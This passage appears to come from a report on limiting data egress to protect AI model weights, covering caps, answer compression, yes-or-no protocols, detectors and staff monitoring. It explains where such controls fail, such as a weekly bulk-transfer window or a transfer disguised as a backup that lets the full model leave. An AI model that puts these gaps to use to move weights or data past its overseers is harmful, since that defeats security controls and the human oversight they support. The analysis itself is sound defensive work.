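Removing the model's reasoning from its answers affects customers little, but people who evaluate a model often want to read its reasoning. Greenblatt proposed storing all the text inside the data centre, having another AI monitor it, and sending out only what that AI flags for review. He would do the same with "best-of-N" sampling, in which a model writes several answers and releases only the best, so the rejected ones can stay inside. He warned that this adds complexity, because a later request may depend on the hidden text. The data centre then has to keep that text and label it so that outside systems can refer to it.

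The draft relies on encrypted disks for transfers that still exceed the limit. A courier who carries 3.6 TB on a six-hour trip moves data at an average of 1.3 Gbit/s, far faster than any cap that would protect the model. Six hours is an acceptable wait for someone who needs one large file, but it is too long for a training run that exchanges gradients every minute.

Training spread over several sites therefore "may prove infeasible", according to the draft, or may need methods very different from today's. The draft's one example, described as speculative, is reinforcement learning with gradients exchanged once a day by disk. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This suits infrequent exchange better than most training because much of the computing goes into the attempts, which each site can make with its own copy of the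 model. But if a step would otherwise take a minute, a daily exchange replaces 1,440 joint updates with one, and nobody knows how well a frontier model would learn that way.

Sending disks by courier also adds work and risk. If three sites each sent a disk to a fourth every day and got one back, couriers would make about 2,200 deliveries a year. The draft requires two people to authorise operations on the weights, and at least one of them must hold the highest of the draft's five clearance levels.

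The task force leaves open whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If that is possible, companies might be able to connect their enclaves. Otherwise, the draft expects the disk rule to "significantly constrain or preclude" training across sites.

### A burden nobody has measured in public

No AI company appears to have published how much an egress cap slows its research or raises the cost of its service. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its first version of the ASL-3 protections would almost certainly have flaws and that it hoped to debug them quickly. That suggests some friction, but not how much time or money was lost. RAND's interviewees disagreed about whether rate limits would ruin legitimate work, but they gave opinions rather than measurements. The SL5 draft sets no threshold, so nobody can work out the slowdown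 or expense from it either. The task force has asked companies to share their experience of implementing the draft.

The closest thing to a user's account is a rough estimate by Rinberg in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that his colleagues sent AI models about 20 times as much data as they received. A cap on only the data leaving the model's servers would not restrict about 95% of that traffic. But the colleagues mostly use models through ordinary interfaces, and the estimate doesn't cover teams that copy checkpoints or record activations.

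### Shrinking the answers

A public service can't move its customers into an enclave, but it can send them fewer bits. Greenblatt proposed placing the same small language model on both sides of the boundary, one that the company could afford to lose. Software on the inside uses the small model's predictions to compress each answer by arithmetic coding, which gives likely tokens short codes. A token to which the small model gives probability *p* costs about −log₂ *p* bits:

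- At 90%, it costs 0.15 bits.
- At 50%, it costs 1 bit.
- At 0.1%, it costs 10 bits.

The outer machine makes the same predictions with its own copy of the small model, so it can recover the exact text.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tests this on real chatbot conversations, with Mistral-7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters, as the small model. Mistral-7B compressed the text to 0.18 of its token size. Rinberg and his co-authors then trained ten LoRAs for it, each on a topic such as code or role-play. The right LoRA lowered the ratio to 0.09. When software chose the LoRA from the customer's prompt alone, it picked the right topic only 55% of the time, but the ratio was still 0.10 because even a LoRA for the wrong topic helps.

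"Token size" here means the number of bits needed to pick one token from the full vocabulary, which is about 15 for Mistral-7B and about 17 for the larger vocabulary used in the same paper's yes-or-no experiments. At three-quarters of a word per token and 6 bytes per word, plain text takes about 36 bits per token, so a ratio of 0.10 with Mistral-7B shrinks plain text to about 4% of its original size.

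Rewriting the answers saves more, but customers no longer get the original wording. Rinberg and his co-authors asked Anthropic's large model, Opus, to restate its solutions as briefly as possible while keeping enough information to infer the answer. On 90 competition maths problems, the original solutions compressed to 0.073 of their token size, and the rewrites compressed to 0.039 of that original size. Choosing the most compressible of ten rewrites lowered the figure to 0.034. The rewrites were about four times shorter than the originals, but their compressed size was only about half as large because concise text is harder to predict.

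The table applies these results to the text service with 100 million users, which sends about 670 billion tokens a day. It assumes a cap equal to average traffic.

| Form of the answers | Bits per original token | Total per day | Time to move the 225 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 36 | 3 TB | 1.8 hours |
| Uncompressed tokens | 15 | 1.25 TB | 4.3 hours |
| Exact text, compressed with a LoRA chosen from the prompt | 1.45 | 120 GB | 45 hours |
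| Rewritten text, then compressed | about 0.6 | 50 GB | 4.5 days |

Exact compression more than offsets a thief's 16-fold compression of the weights, but it still leaves the company less than two days. The last row is optimistic because it applies a result from competition maths to ordinary conversation. A terse solution may also be less useful to a student than a full explanation, and the experiments didn't measure clarity.

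The results also weaken Greenblatt's calculation for GPT-6, which relied on a tenth of a bit per token. At 1.45 bits, his short books for everyone on Earth would take up more space than the weights. The experiments didn't test his proposal to train the large model to write text that the small one could predict, so fewer bits per token may be possible.

Compression adds engineering work as well. Both copies of the small model have to calculate exactly the same probabilities. If a rounding difference changes one of them, all the text decoded after that point can be garbled. A company can use matching hardware for both copies, or restart the encoding at intervals so that an error spoils only one block of text.

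Customers also expect to see an answer as the model writes it, which requires many small messages and wastes bandwidth. Greenblatt suggested that each message carry ten tokens for each of 128 requests. At a tenth of a bit per token, each message would hold 128 bits of text, while the standard internet headers take up at least 320. He therefore assumed that the company would write its own network protocol.

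### Ten yes-or-no answers

The most extreme method in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* works like the game of Twenty Questions. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, sits outside the boundary, and Opus sits inside:

1. Haiku drafts an answer to the customer's question.
2. It writes ten yes-or-no questions about its draft, such as whether a certain step is correct.
3. A second copy of Haiku inside the boundary produces the same questions from the same prompt, so nobody has to send them in.
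4. Opus answers them, and only those ten bits cross the boundary.
5. Haiku revises its draft.

If every page of text counted as one answer, the service with 100 million users would send a billion answers a day, or 1.25 GB at 10 bits each. A thief would then need 180 days to move the 225 GB file.

The ten bits recovered 23 to 72% of the gap between Haiku and Opus on easier tests, and 7 to 38% on harder ones. But Haiku might improve simply because it gets a second look at its own work, so Rinberg and his co-authors ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions and nothing crossed the boundary. The table covers problems that Haiku first got wrong and a larger model could solve, and gives the share that were then corrected.

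| Test | Problems | Opus answers (%) | Haiku answers its own questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 110 | 23.3 | 19.1 |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 27.5 | 28.6 |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 37.3 | 28.1 |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 72.2 | 66.7 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 34 | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 44 | 37.9 | 36.4 |
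| Expert questions (HLE) | 206 | 7.9 | 6.5 |

When the results are weighted by the number of problems, Haiku corrected about 118 of the 557 with Opus's help and about 107 without it, so the ten bits from Opus account for only about 11 extra problems. The 72% figure comes from 12 problems and varied widely between runs.

Even this small gain may be overstated, because Opus could see the correct answer when it replied. In real use, nobody would know the answer in advance. Asking 100 questions instead of 10 helped only slightly and inconsistently. Letting Opus write the questions helped more on some tests, raising the share for short programs from 37.9% to 51.5%, but that would put the strong model on the wrong side of the boundary.

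Yes-or-no answers also can't easily supply a fact that the small model lacks, such as the first five decimal places of √17. The tests covered only tasks whose answers a program could check, which excludes most advice and creative writing.

Rinberg says the method isn't ready for production. When it fails, the company has to send a longer answer, and these longer answers soon make up most of the traffic. If the protocol handled 30% of answers and the service rewrote the rest, the daily total would fall only from 50 GB to 35 GB, and the thief would need about six days instead of four and a half.

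### What detectors cost to run

A detector can let a checkpoint or a video through at full speed, so its most obvious cost is analysts' time rather than slower transfers. How much time it takes depends partly on the cap. If a theft can finish in 54 minutes, somebody has to be ready to act at any hour. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes at least five people per post, each working 40 hours, before allowing for holidays. If the cap makes the theft take 375 days, the company doesn't need a night shift for this purpose.

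Retraining the detector when traffic changes also takes up engineers' time. Published figures for these burdens at AI companies seem as scarce as those for caps.

A detector that blocks traffic automatically will sometimes block legitimate traffic. The volume alarm in the earlier example, set at 10% above average, goes off falsely on about eight days a year. If each alarm stopped all outbound traffic for half an hour, 100 million users would lose the service for about four hours a year. Blocking a single server would affect far fewer people, but it wouldn't stop a theft spread over thousands of servers.

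Searching old records can also be a huge job. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet. Anthropic was examining how its models behaved, not looking for stolen weights. If the transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens, they would take up about 9.6 TB, more than twice as much as the 3.6 TB model, so under a tight cap such a search would have to run inside the boundary.

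The article also notes that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A company that pays for closer monitoring may therefore also have more incidents to report than a competitor that doesn't.

Detectors that look for insiders have to watch employees. Under the SL5 draft, monitoring ranges from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest clearance levels to intensive tracking of how people at the highest level use restricted systems. The NIST guidance that the draft builds on also recommends using personnel records, because conflicts with colleagues and other signs of discontent precede some insider crimes. It warns that this could raise serious privacy concerns and says lawyers should be involved. The task force doesn't yet know how much of this monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws. Several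 leading AI companies are based in California.

Anthropic already does some monitoring of this kind. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists automatic monitoring of how staff use Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and monitoring of proposed code changes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's later report, notes that this after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. Closing those gaps would mean watching more people. A cap works without identifying who sent a file, so it intrudes much less on staff.

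### Who pays, and what exceptions do to a cap

A cap mostly burdens a few people: researchers who move bulk data, and customers who want images, video or long answers. Teams that train a model within a single enclave may hardly notice it. Interpretability researchers and outside evaluators could lose more, because they need activations and transcripts that the cap makes hard to export. Hindering their work would be awkward for a safety measure, which is a good reason to give them proper facilities inside the boundary.

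A detector spreads the burden more widely than a cap does. The security team spends time on it every day, monitored employees give up some privacy, and a few customers lose service when it makes a mistake. People outside the company would bear much of the harm if someone misused a stolen model, but they don't take part in the daily argument over whether a project should wait for a disk, so pressure inside the company is likely to favour loosening the cap.

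A cap usually loosens through exceptions, each of which may be reasonable. Suppose a company with a 45 GB annual cap gives one team an extra 1 GB a day. The total rises to 410 GB a year, and the minimum time to steal a 225 GB file of model weights falls from five years to about 200 days. With ten such exceptions, it falls to 22 days.

An exception for bulk transfers can remove the protection altogether. If the company opens a 10 Gbit/s link for one hour a week to copy checkpoints, the average over the week is only 60 Mbit/s. But 4.5 TB can leave in that hour, enough for the entire 3.6 TB model without compression.

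Detectors also accumulate exceptions. Analysts tired of false alarms may tell the detector to ignore nightly backups, and a thief who can make a transfer look like a backup can then send any amount of data. An exception to a cap is easier to control, because the company can give it a limit and an expiry date and add it to the total. For example, Karvonen suggested letting 1 GB a day bypass his text filter, and at that rate the 225 GB file would take 225 days to move.
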